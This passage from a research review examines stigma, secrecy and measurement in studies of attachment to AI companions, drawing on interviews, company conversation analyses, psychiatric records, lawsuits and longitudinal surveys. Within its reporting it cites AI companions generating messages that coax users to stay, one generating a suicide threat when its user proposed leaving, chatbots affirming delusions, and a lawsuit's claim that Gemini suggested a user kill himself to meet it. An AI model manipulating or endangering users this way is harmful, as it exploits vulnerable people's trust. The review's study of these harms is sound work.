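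If stigma fades, surveys from different years will be harder to compare. Suppose 6% of adults are attached to a chatbot at the time of each of two surveys, but half of them admit it in the first and two-thirds in the second. The reported figure would rise from 3% to 4% only because more people were willing to admit it.

### Disapproval that comes from concern

Some disapproval of AI companions may be justified. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) accuse companies of exploiting loneliness and turning intimacy into a commodity. Someone can accept that argument and still respect the people who use the products.

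Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions* argues that moral panic about users has drawn attention away from the companies, and that serious harm appears relatively unlikely for most healthy adults who seek intimacy from AI. The first claim seems right, but the second is less certain because the research behind it may be missing users who are ashamed or doing badly.

Contempt could also make a harmful attachment worse. In the *60 Minutes* video, Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney warned that public stigma can make users rely more on the AI as their only source of comfort. This is plausible, since someone who stops confiding in friends for fear of mockery has fewer people to talk to, but the comments on the video can't show whether it happens.

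Well-meant concern can also keep people from talking about their attachments. A teenager who expects her parents to take away her phone has as much reason to hide an attachment as one who expects them to laugh. Even if most of the 39% who think chatbots hurt lonely people feel only sympathy for those people, some users will keep quiet so that others don't worry about them.

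## Interviews and diaries on secrecy and disclosure

Most people who give interviews about an attachment to a chatbot have already told someone about it, often strangers online, and many hide it from someone else. Surveys can measure how many people keep such a secret, but interviews let people explain why they told, for example, their mother but not their colleagues, and what happened when they told someone.

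Two interview studies on privacy came out in January 2026. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed people who had dated an AI. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed users of companion apps, including a few who said they never shared anything private with the chatbot. In September, Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, described how AI companions discourage users from leaving. That paper's sample size, recruitment and average interview length match those of their study of how AI romances begin and end, so both papers probably used the same 16 participants.

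| Study | Fieldwork | People interviewed | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *'My Dataset of Love'* | September 2024–March 2025 | 12 Chinese speakers dating an AI, and 11 other AI users | RedNote for the 12, who needed more than 30 posts about their AI partner |
| Pang and colleagues | November 2024–May 2025 | 30 Chinese speakers with an AI partner | RedNote; at least ten posts or comments about the partner |
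| Chiu and Foote | February–March 2025 | 15 companion-app users aged 18 to 44 | A paid survey site and a Replika subreddit |
| Ma and colleagues | April–July 2025 | 17 people: seven in China, seven in the United States, three elsewhere | Reddit, Discord and RedNote |
| *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* | November 2025 | 20 long-term users, many of them in the United States | Eight subreddits; no payment |
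| Chen and Hiniker | Spring and summer 2026 | 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI between the ages of 18 and 25 | Reddit, RedNote, Discord and direct messages |

### Who knows and who does not

People attached to a conversational AI often tell other users about it. Twelve of Ma and colleagues' 17 participants were active in online communities, where they found support and swapped tips. Some kept these communities separate from the rest of their lives. One American man used his real name on the Discord server he shared with friends and a different name on the server for Nomi, a companion app.

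One woman in Pang and colleagues' study made her relationship with an AI public in stages. She made songs and mock advertisements with her AI and posted them on WeChat and QQ, two Chinese messaging services, where old friends could see them. She was too shy to post on RedNote, but the friendly replies encouraged her to comment there, and she made friends with another woman who had an AI partner. Sharing a song is less risky than announcing a romance and may have helped her judge how people would react.

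People can be open about their AI use with one group and hide it from another. The man in Chen and Hiniker's study who hid all his AI use from his artist friends was open about it at home. When he had an autistic meltdown, his family would tell him, "Use your Kindroid!", meaning his companion app. He would go to his room, talk to his AI boyfriends for about 20 minutes and come back calmer. On a survey, he could truthfully answer yes both to whether anyone knew about his AI partners and to whether he hid them.

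Some people with an AI partner also have a human one, including ten of Pang and colleagues' 30 participants and five of Ma and colleagues' 17. One American woman in the second study first asked ChatGPT for workout advice and later held a marriage ceremony with it. She bought custom rings, engraved inside with words the chatbot had suggested, but was afraid to wear them when her husband was home. She said he would ask about the engraving and never understand why she had spent the money.

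Few participants described telling a therapist. One woman's therapist had suggested that she chat with AI to relieve her emotions, so she had little to disclose, at least at first. The man in Brazil who felt he couldn't tell anyone about his romance with ChatGPT stopped taking his anxiety medication and ended therapy during the relationship. He told Chen and Hiniker that his anxiety had improved a lot. If he also hid the relationship from his therapist, no clinician had the chance to consider whether stopping treatment was wise.

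### What they fear

Many participants feared what other people would think of them. Pang and colleagues use the term "closeted intimacy" to describe how people hid an AI partner from friends and family to avoid seeming "delusional" or emotionally deficient. A participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* expected people to think they had "a deviation". Another disliked being treated as someone who needed rescuing.

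In some circles, people object to AI itself more than to the attachment, so admitting to using ChatGPT for spreadsheets might be no safer. One participant in the same study chose carefully whom to tell about insights that came from AI, "especially in queer and progressive circles". The man with the artist friends had the same problem.

Eleven of Ma and colleagues' participants also feared that the contents of their chats might be exposed, especially to people they knew. A Chinese student said he would feel "really ashamed" if his sexual conversations became public. A Dutch man pointed out that some people discover through their chatbot that they are gay, and that a leak could reveal this to their parents or wife. Someone in that position might hide their chatbot use to keep their sexuality private.

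### What happened after they told

The worst reactions came from strangers. A participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* posted a screenshot of a conversation with their companion and deleted it within two hours. People called them psychotic, threatened them with rape and death, and threatened to publish their personal details. The participant also knew a woman who received harassing letters after her details were published. Another participant, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by their own support group.

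Disclosure to a partner went better for an American truck driver in Ma and colleagues' study. He had told his girlfriend about his AI girlfriend, and she became jealous after he spent Valentine's Day stargazing with the AI through a telescope connected to his phone. After many conversations, the couple agreed that he would not buy the AI gifts or take it on dates, and his girlfriend accepted the rest.

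Criticism can lead people to hide a relationship with an AI instead of ending it. One Kindroid user felt ashamed after friends criticised his relationship, and he stopped for a while. He was lonely without it, so he went back and lied about it, though he told Chen and Hiniker that he hated "living a lie".

These accounts probably leave out some of the most ordinary outcomes. If a woman tells her sister about her attachment and the sister shrugs and changes the subject, the woman has little to describe in an interview.

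### Cover stories

Some people deny using AI at all, while others admit to only some of their use. General-purpose assistants make partial honesty easy, because having ChatGPT open on a phone needs no explanation. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* told their children only about using AI for business.

Some participants in Pang and colleagues' study presented their AI partner as an extension of otome games, story-based romance games made mainly for women, in which the player courts fictional men. These games are familiar in East Asia, so the comparison makes an AI boyfriend sound like a hobby. The researchers think the comparison helps protect people from stigma but can play down what is new about AI partners, which reply to whatever the user says.

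The comparison may also be sincere. Six of the 12 people with AI partners in *'My Dataset of Love'* played romance games, and some may think of an AI boyfriend as another kind of game.

People sometimes use conversational AI in private for reasons other than secrecy. One of Pang and colleagues' participants opened the app only late at night, alone with the lights off, "so the outside world couldn't interfere with us". She seems to have done this more to protect the mood than to hide her use of the app.

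### How shame can lead people to a chatbot

Stigma can make people hide that they use a chatbot, but it can also be part of why they started confiding in one. Someone who is ashamed of being lonely or depressed may prefer a listener that seems unable to think less of them.

Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22. A teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because she didn't feel judged. A young adult with "severe trust issues" struggled to discuss some experiences without assurance that what they said "won't be used against me". Others wanted to spare their friends, including one who stopped talking to a friend about problems with a partner because the friend had just been through a break-up, and used a chatbot instead.

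It can be hard to tell whether people keep problems from their friends to spare them or out of shame. One young woman interviewed by Hopelab, a non-profit concerned with young people's well-being, said that people don't want to "trauma dump" on their friends and that some things are "best dealt with on your own". She may have been considerate, embarrassed or both. Hopelab did not choose its interviewees for being attached to a chatbot, and some strongly opposed using AI for emotional support. The interviews therefore show why young people might confide in a chatbot, but not that doing so leads to attachment.

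Adults gave similar reasons. A Replika user told Chiu and Foote that it was easier to confide in the app because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Another participant shared "medium range" secrets about relationships and sex but kept back the "deep, deep secrets". Elon University found that 39% of companion users tell AI things they would not tell other people, but they may still keep some things from it.

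In Chen and Hiniker's study, a woman with depression and anxiety said that her friends preferred her when she was cheerful, but that she could "just be honest" with Claude. She also said she had become much better at taking her medication. A chatbot that did not seem to judge her may have made treatment easier for her, while the man in Brazil gave up treatment.

Both kinds of shame can affect the same person. The 21-year-old woman turned to AI partly because she feared boring her friends and family with her problems, and mocking videos then made her ashamed of using it. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* argues that stigma cuts users off from conversations that could help them evaluate their experiences, and so makes them more dependent on the companies and on other users. Her story is consistent with the start of such a cycle, but nobody has followed people over time to see whether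 shame deepens their attachment.

Hopelab also cites a 2026 study by McBain and colleagues, in which most young people who used AI for mental health advice told nobody about it. Shame is only one possible reason, because people also look up symptoms online without telling anyone.

Chatbots can also seem judgemental. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* said, "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling", after OpenAI's safety system changed the tone of a conversation and displayed a blue badge. A safety feature like this may feel like judgement to someone who came to the chatbot to escape it.

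### The study that found no stigma

*'My Dataset of Love'* states in its abstract that users' willingness to confide in their AI companions "led to increased positivity without social stigma". This claim is narrower than the paper's finding of no evidence of stigma, which appears to contradict Pang and colleagues' account of closeted intimacy.

The two studies share authors and seem to share several participants. Both include AI partners called Warm, Cal, Zero and Sun. In both, a married woman compares Warm favourably with her husband and calls him her "dataset of love". Differences between the two groups of participants therefore can't fully explain the contradiction.

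The findings on secrecy and disclosure are easier to reconcile if the studies were describing different audiences. People can tell an AI anything without fear of judgement, post about the relationship to an approving audience on RedNote, and still hide it from their parents. *'My Dataset of Love'* focused on how AI relationships develop and how they compare with human romance and romance games. Pang and colleagues asked about society's view of AI romance, and their interviewees were relieved not to have to defend themselves. Some said they had held back with earlier interviewers who seemed sceptical.

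*'My Dataset of Love'* also contains signs of stigma. The woman who built Zero described managing trolls in the comments on Zero's social media account, and a man without an AI partner said that the public did not widely accept such relationships. The study's conclusion is credible for what people felt able to tell their AI and perhaps for how their followers reacted, but the study does not show that they could safely tell everyone else.

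### Culture, gender and kind of bond

Pang and colleagues suggest that AI romance may carry less stigma in East Asia, where many people know romance games, fan fiction and virtual idols. In one well-known case that supports this, Lisa, the Chinese influencer who made AI romance popular on RedNote, introduced her ChatGPT boyfriend to her mother, who praised him for looking after her daughter. Chen and Hiniker's study offers a weaker hint, as none of the five people they quote when discussing stigma was among the study's six Asian participants.

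Five quotations are too few to establish a cultural difference, and many of Pang and colleagues' Chinese-speaking participants still hid their AI partners. People may find it easier to explain an AI partner by comparing it to a familiar game, but their families may still disapprove. Ma and colleagues interviewed people in China and the West but chose not to compare cultures.

The evidence on gender is just as limited. The participant who received rape threats thought people were uncomfortable with neurodivergent women expressing their sexuality in public. That may be right, but the study did not compare the abuse men and women received. In Chen and Hiniker's more balanced sample, three of the five people quoted about stigma were men. Both RedNote studies had difficulty recruiting men, which could mean that fewer men on the platform have AI partners or that fewer are willing to talk about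 them.

The kind of bond seems to matter more. People hide romance and sex more carefully than emotional support, perhaps because they can describe support as a way of coping. The Kindroid user's family encouraged him to use the app to calm down. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had once hoped her AI relationship would last forever but later called it "a free therapy option". She may have changed her mind, but the new description would also be much easier to give a friend.

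### Whether other users relieve shame or protect harmful use

Other users can offer companionship and perspective. The woman who made songs with her AI told Pang and colleagues that support from the community helped people care less about what others thought. Her married friend contacted women who had become absorbed in their AI partners and helped them manage their emotions. Pang and colleagues conclude that such friendships give people a view from outside the relationship and make isolation less likely. However, this conclusion rests largely on a helper's account of her own efforts. The researchers also recruited through the community, so they were unlikely to meet people it hadn't helped.

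Communities can also deepen these attachments. The Dutch man in Ma and colleagues' study learned from other users how to role-play a ten-month pregnancy with his AI partner. This may have been harmless, but other members were unlikely to ask whether it was a good idea.

These forums do challenge some beliefs, sometimes by sending people away. The truck driver, who moderated a subreddit for people with AI partners, said he directed anyone who believed AI was sentient to another community, so that they would "leave us alone with all your delusional nonsense". Those believers end up among others who agree with them. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had wondered or firmly believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death. One had stopped on his way home because he thought his companion might have come into the real world to find him.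 The people who may most need a friend to question such beliefs may also be the least welcome in forums where others would do so.

Companies that run user communities have a further conflict of interest. A participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* said that when users reported problems in companion-app forums, the lead developer suggested the users had caused them, deleted negative posts and blocked people. Another left Nomi because its developers became confrontational with people who raised legitimate issues on the company's Discord server. One of Ma and colleagues' participants, however, trusted Nomi partly because he could talk to its chief executive on that server. The server could reassure loyal users while driving critics away, so a study that recruited from it would reach mostly loyal users.

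Challenges from outside the community do not always work either. In Pang and colleagues' study, the woman whose therapist had first suggested AI said her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed her getting worse. She had become more selfish and easily upset. The therapist then advised her not to rely on AI too much, but she could not accept this because she felt the AI "must be on my side".

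Secrecy may matter most when someone tries to leave. Chen and Hiniker report that companions generated messages that coaxed users into staying, and that one generated a suicide threat when its user suggested ending the relationship. Someone who had told nobody about the relationship would have no friend or other user to tell them that the threat was only text from a program.

Overall, the interviews suggest that support from other users relieves shame about having an AI partner. It is unknown whether this support also reduces harm, because none of these studies compared community members with similar people who had no such support.

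### Who declined to take part

Shame kept some people out of these studies. Ma and colleagues report that some potential participants felt ashamed or uncomfortable about discussing their AI partners, although many became interested once the researchers explained the study. *'My Dataset of Love'* met with suspicion about its purpose. Pang and colleagues do not say how many of the people they contacted refused out of embarrassment and how many never saw the message.

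Some of the people Ma and colleagues approached asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined. Two others joined because their AI had encouraged them. People who consult a chatbot about such a decision may be unusually attached to it, so its answer could affect how many strongly attached people a study includes. A chatbot's replies can also influence what people tell others. The woman with the rings felt guilty for posting intimate conversations online without asking her AI husband, and deleted them. The chatbot replied that general updates were fine but some things should stay private.

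People who want to defend AI relationships may be more willing to take part in these studies. Many of Ma and colleagues' participants hoped to improve understanding of AI romance, and four of the 17 refused payment. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* acknowledges that recruiting from companion communities favours reflective and articulate users.

What people disclose also depends on the interviewer. The main researchers in Pang and colleagues' study were women who used conversational AI and knew romance games well, and two had tried intimacy with an AI. They told participants this, and some participants shared sexual and romantic details that they said they would have kept from a sceptic. Participants may also have been less willing to criticise AI romance in front of sympathetic interviewers.

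### Why interviews cannot give rates

The 65% of participants who feared exposure in Ma and colleagues' study is not a reliable estimate for people with AI partners in general. With only 17 participants, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 40% to 85%, even if they had been chosen at random. The sample was not random, and people who worry about privacy may have been especially keen or especially reluctant to join a study of it.

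Counts from interviews are also hard to interpret because interviews don't all cover the same topics. A researcher may follow up on a hidden ring with one person and spend the time on a lost chat history with the next. Someone who never mentions hiding an AI partner may be open about it, or the subject may not have come up.

Interviewing more people in the same way would not solve this. Ma and colleagues stopped looking for new themes after 14 interviews and used three more to check that none emerged. Chiu and Foote heard little new after about ten. This suggests that both studies had covered the main experiences of the people they could reach through those channels. Someone who had never joined a forum or told anyone about their AI partner might have said something quite different.

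## Company records, clinical records and lawsuits

People who tell nobody about their attachment to a chatbot have usually still expressed it in conversations that a company stores. Companies can analyse those conversations without asking for volunteers, so their figures can include people who would ignore a survey or refuse an interview. Psychiatric records and lawsuits also include people who never joined a study, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

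### How software labels conversations

Companies use language models to label conversations because there are far too many for staff to read, and reading them would invade users' privacy. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations this way in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment before, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

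The team wrote 25 questions for the model. Five were about the whole conversation and covered loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If the model found one of these, it answered more detailed related questions, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot had used a pet name. The team kept only the answers, and nobody read the chats. They analysed only English conversations and had checked the questions against only a small set of examples.

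Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English rarely or never showed any given emotional sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

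Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use. That is probably true of ChatGPT in general, but their evidence comes from a group they chose because they expected it to show a lot of emotional use. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

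The labels seem to reflect real differences between users. About 400 of the mostly English-speaking users also answered a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations. However, users could ignore the survey, which reintroduced self-selection. The survey also appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

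### OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", as did 0.03% of messages. Platformer applied the first figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Polish news site Press.pl. The same rate would give 1.8 million people, but the rate may have changed as the product and its users changed.

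For this estimate, OpenAI looked only for signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. A woman who calls ChatGPT her husband but sees her friends every week and is doing well at work might not count.

Classifier error matters a lot when what is being measured is this rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million users have such an attachment. If the software finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000 users, the company will report a rate of 0.15% when the true rate is 0.10%, and nearly half of the people it flags will not have such an attachment. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it does not say how many.

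The weekly window, on the other hand, could make the figure too low. If people with such attachments use ChatGPT every week but show clear signs of attachment in only one week out of five, a weekly figure of 0.15% would mean that 0.75% of users have one.

The two percentages also suggest that the software flags people on the basis of few messages. If both cover the same week, the average flagged user sent a fifth as many flagged messages as the average user sends in total, which would be four if the average user sends 20 messages a week.

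### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published several analyses of its own. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 as affective, meaning that people sought things such as personal advice, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

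These figures are partly due to Anthropic training Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, which was common in the Character.AI chats that Zhang and colleagues studied. Anthropic also excluded role-play with fewer than four messages from the user, and conversations meant mainly to produce content, such as stories. The results might therefore miss someone who has Claude write stories about the two of them as a couple.

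According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the software agreed with human raters on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. That is good enough for a rough estimate of overall affective use. But the raters labelled only 100 conversations, all shared voluntarily by users, so the test may have included few examples of companionship.

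The appendix also reports that no affective category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few heavy users did not drive the results. But the company sampled conversations at random over 13 days, and such a sample may catch only one of a heavy user's many conversations. The average therefore does not show that most people who sought company from Claude did so only once.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, or about 6%, people asked what they should do in their personal lives, and 12% of those conversations were about relationships. Newsday reported that about 6% of Claude's users sought personal guidance. But with only one conversation per user, the result would also be about 6% if every user asked for guidance in one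 out of 17 conversations.

Neither of these analyses measured attachment directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured it on a four-level scale in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A typical remark at the moderate level is "you understand me better than anyone", and one at the severe level is "I don't know who I am without you". Severe vulnerability, the most common of the four risk factors measured, appeared in about one in 300 conversations. Severe attachment was less common but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 that showed severe attachment.

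The software's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but it could still rate a conversation as severe when a person would call it moderate. The software also rated each conversation separately, so it could miss an attachment that showed only across months of ordinary chats.

Sharma and colleagues found that signs of risk became more common over time in conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, especially after May 2025. Those users selected themselves by pressing a feedback button, and the researchers note that a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise.

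### Messages, conversations and weekly users

OpenAI's newer usage figures show more personal use, but they also measure different things. A 2025 OpenAI study put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Newsday reports that "self-expression", which also includes casual chat, more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9% of messages. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an internal document that an employee shared with The New York Times, which put requests for life advice at about 15% of conversations. Nearly half of those were about relationships and other interpersonal problems.

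| Source | Date | What counted | Share of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03% |
| Sharma and colleagues | December 2025 | Severe attachment to Claude | Conversations | Over 0.01% |
| Anthropic | April 2025 | Companionship or role-play with Claude | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
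| Anthropic | April 2025 | Any affective use of Claude | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic | March–April 2026 | Personal guidance from Claude | Conversations, one per user | About 6% |
| Newsday | June 2026 | Self-expression on ChatGPT | Messages | 9% |
| Faisal | Reported November 2026 | Life advice from ChatGPT | Conversations | About 15% |

Estimates of how common attachment is can differ greatly depending on whether they count people, conversations or messages. In a hypothetical week, 1,000 people use a chatbot. Of these, 990 have five short practical conversations of four messages each, and the other ten each have one 200-message conversation with the chatbot as their partner. The attached people are 1% of users but account for only 0.2% of conversations and 9% of messages. If their conversations were twice as long the following week, their share of messages would nearly double without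 anyone new becoming attached.

A category's share of messages can also rise because other kinds of use move elsewhere. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work fell from 51.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests to 32.2%. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex. Suppose people send 100 messages, including 50 for work and five personal reflections. If half the work messages move to a business account, personal reflections rise from 5% to 6.7% of the remaining messages, even though people wrote the same number of them.

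Each company also sees only its own users. Someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and has a partner on Replika would look unattached in OpenAI's records. The companies can't see much of a person's life outside the chat either. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, users' language became slightly more positive over the course of affective conversations, but the company says it cannot claim this reflects a lasting emotional benefit.

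The companies also have an interest in the results. Low rates make their products look safe, though a company might also want to show that people find its product personally valuable. The companies decide what counts as attachment, where to set the threshold and what to publish. OpenAI released its 0.15% estimate alongside claims that its latest model handled such conversations much better. Outsiders cannot easily check the figures, although Anthropic ran a pilot in 2026 in which teams at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations.

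### Searches of psychiatric records

Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that healthcare providers' records are probably the best source of representative data on harm from chatbots. The main example is a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues (2026), who searched the notes of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that staff had written more than ten million notes about the nearly 54,000 patients these services treated between September 2022 and June 2025.

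Aarhus University's *New research* describes 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for their mental illness. The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Futurism reports that the researchers also found 32 cases in which using chatbots for therapy or companionship appeared constructive. Clinicians have more reason to record that a chatbot fed a patient's paranoia than that it kept the patient company, so the similar numbers do not mean that harm and benefit are about equally common.

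The 38 cases amount to about seven in every 10,000 patients. The rate among patients who used chatbots is unknown because nobody knows how many did. If a tenth of the patients used them, about 0.7% of users had recorded harm, and if half did, about 0.14%. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic, notes that there are hardly any estimates of how many clinical patients use chatbots for mental health. Reiter says the Danish notes came from 1.5 million people, but that is roughly the region's population, and dividing by it would make the harm look nearly 30 times rarer.

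The true number of harmed patients could be much higher than 38. A case was counted only if the patient told a clinician about the chatbot, or behaved in a way that revealed it, and the clinician wrote it down. The search terms would also have missed a note that mentioned only "Replika" or "an AI girlfriend". Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that they were seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thought that part of the increase in such notes came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

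Secrecy affects these records just as it affects surveys. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. A psychiatrist's notes might therefore record that a man uses ChatGPT but not that he believes it is his wife.

In the Danish study, clinicians in an ordinary psychiatric service had recorded apparent harm from chatbots without prompting from newspapers or lawyers. The study does not show that the chatbots caused the patients' decline, since someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. It also was not designed to measure attachment, and a patient can build a delusion with a chatbot's help without feeling attached to the chatbot.

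Summaries of the study can lose these distinctions. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients", which could suggest that all of them used chatbots. The OECD logs the whole study as one entry in its AI incident monitor, so anyone counting entries would count 38 patients as one case.

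### Case reports

Case reports describe one or a few patients in much more detail. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, including drugs, and not the primary cause. A newspaper account of the same patient might have mentioned only the chatbot.

The clinicians suggest that their colleagues ask patients which chatbots they use, how often, what for, and how this affects their work and relationships. If many clinicians ask, the number of recorded cases will rise even if chatbots become no more harmful.

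"AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation* says the existing reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The reports can suggest how this might happen, for example when a chatbot agrees with a patient's delusion and helps the patient elaborate it. A large literature also does not necessarily mean many cases. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included 119 articles, but some were conceptual papers or tests of how chatbots answer invented patients.

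### Lawsuits over deaths

Newsday describes two lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after weeks of talking to ChatGPT for hours a day, including about how to kill himself. Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36 and lived in Florida, had a romance with Google's Gemini before his suicide. According to his father's lawsuit, Gemini suggested that the two could meet if Gavalas killed himself. OpenAI and Google have denied responsibility in court filings. The Gavalas case is more relevant to attachment because the lawsuit describes a romance.

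Lawsuits can bring out chat logs, which can show what a person wrote and what the chatbot replied, in order. Unlike surveys, the logs don't rely on anyone's memory or willingness to talk, so they can reveal an attachment that the person hid from everyone. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot, which is usually what the two sides dispute. The complaint and the company's response also each present only the messages that side selected.

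### How a case comes to light

Most harms are unlikely to reach a court or a newspaper. After a death, the family looks for reasons and may search the person's phone. If they can unlock it and the chats are still there, they may connect the death to the chatbot. To sue, they then need a lawyer who will take the case. Journalists are more likely to write about it if the victim was young or the messages are shocking.

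Suppose that a woman of 50 gradually stops seeing her friends because she prefers to spend her evenings with a chatbot. Nobody dies, no single message looks alarming, and she may not regard it as harm, so a lawyer would have little basis for a case. If this kind of slow withdrawal is the most common harm, it will rarely appear in lawsuits.

Stigma can keep even severe cases hidden. Parents may not want strangers to know that their son was in love with a chatbot, and a survivor who sues may have to let a court read the messages. But publicity about one case can prompt other families to check a relative's phone. Some people come forward themselves, such as the ChatGPT users who describe their own delusions in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

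Deaths that chatbots prevent are even less likely to be recorded. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI relied on an AI companion to prevent suicide, for example, but surviving does not lead to a lawsuit. Court cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

With this many users, some tragedies will follow heavy chatbot use by coincidence. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at close to the world average rate, about ten per 100,000 a year, there would be about 120,000 suicides among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Someone's use of ChatGPT shortly before dying is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. The evidence is stronger if the logs show the chatbot encouraging the person, and stronger still if the person's plans changed in response.

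One well-documented case of this kind is enough to show that a chatbot can contribute to serious harm, and a company has reason to act on it without waiting for a rate of harm. But the cases alone can't establish that rate, because ten cases could come from a thousand people who were attached to a chatbot or from ten million.

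## Studies over time and randomised trials

Researchers can follow a group of people over time and see whose loneliness changes. Unlike lawsuits, which start from a tragedy and work backwards, these studies can include people to whom nothing much happens. They help show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people choose chatbots, a question that one-off surveys leave open. Both could be true, but so far there is better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots deepen it.

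### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people were probably not attached to a chatbot.

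People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to report more isolation in the following survey.

A plain correlation between use in March and isolation in July would prove little, because some people are lonelier than others all year round. Statistical models for repeated surveys can deal with this by splitting each answer into the person's usual level and a departure from it. If *l* is the departure in loneliness and *u* the departure in chatbot use, a typical model estimates two equations:

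*u*(next survey) = *a* × *u*(now) + *b* × *l*(now) + error

*l*(next survey) = *c* × *l*(now) + *d* × *u*(now) + error

Here *b* measures whether being lonelier than usual precedes using a chatbot more than usual, and *d* measures the reverse. A man who is very lonely all year and chats every night contributes almost nothing to either estimate, because he never departs from his usual level. A woman who becomes lonelier than usual in spring and chats more than usual in summer raises the estimate of *b*. Folk and Dunn describe their results as increases, which is the kind of change such a model estimates.

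The model removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as lifelong shyness, but not of things that change. A depression that begins in March could lead someone to start using a chatbot by July and to withdraw from their friends by November, even if the chatbot did no harm. Folk and Dunn asked about life events such as moving house, break-ups and becoming a parent, and found that none preceded an increase in chatbot use. But a list of events doesn't capture gradual changes, such as a friend calling less and less. The model also assumes that four months is about the right interval, and that people who missed surveys, as more than half of the participants did at least once, resemble those who didn't.

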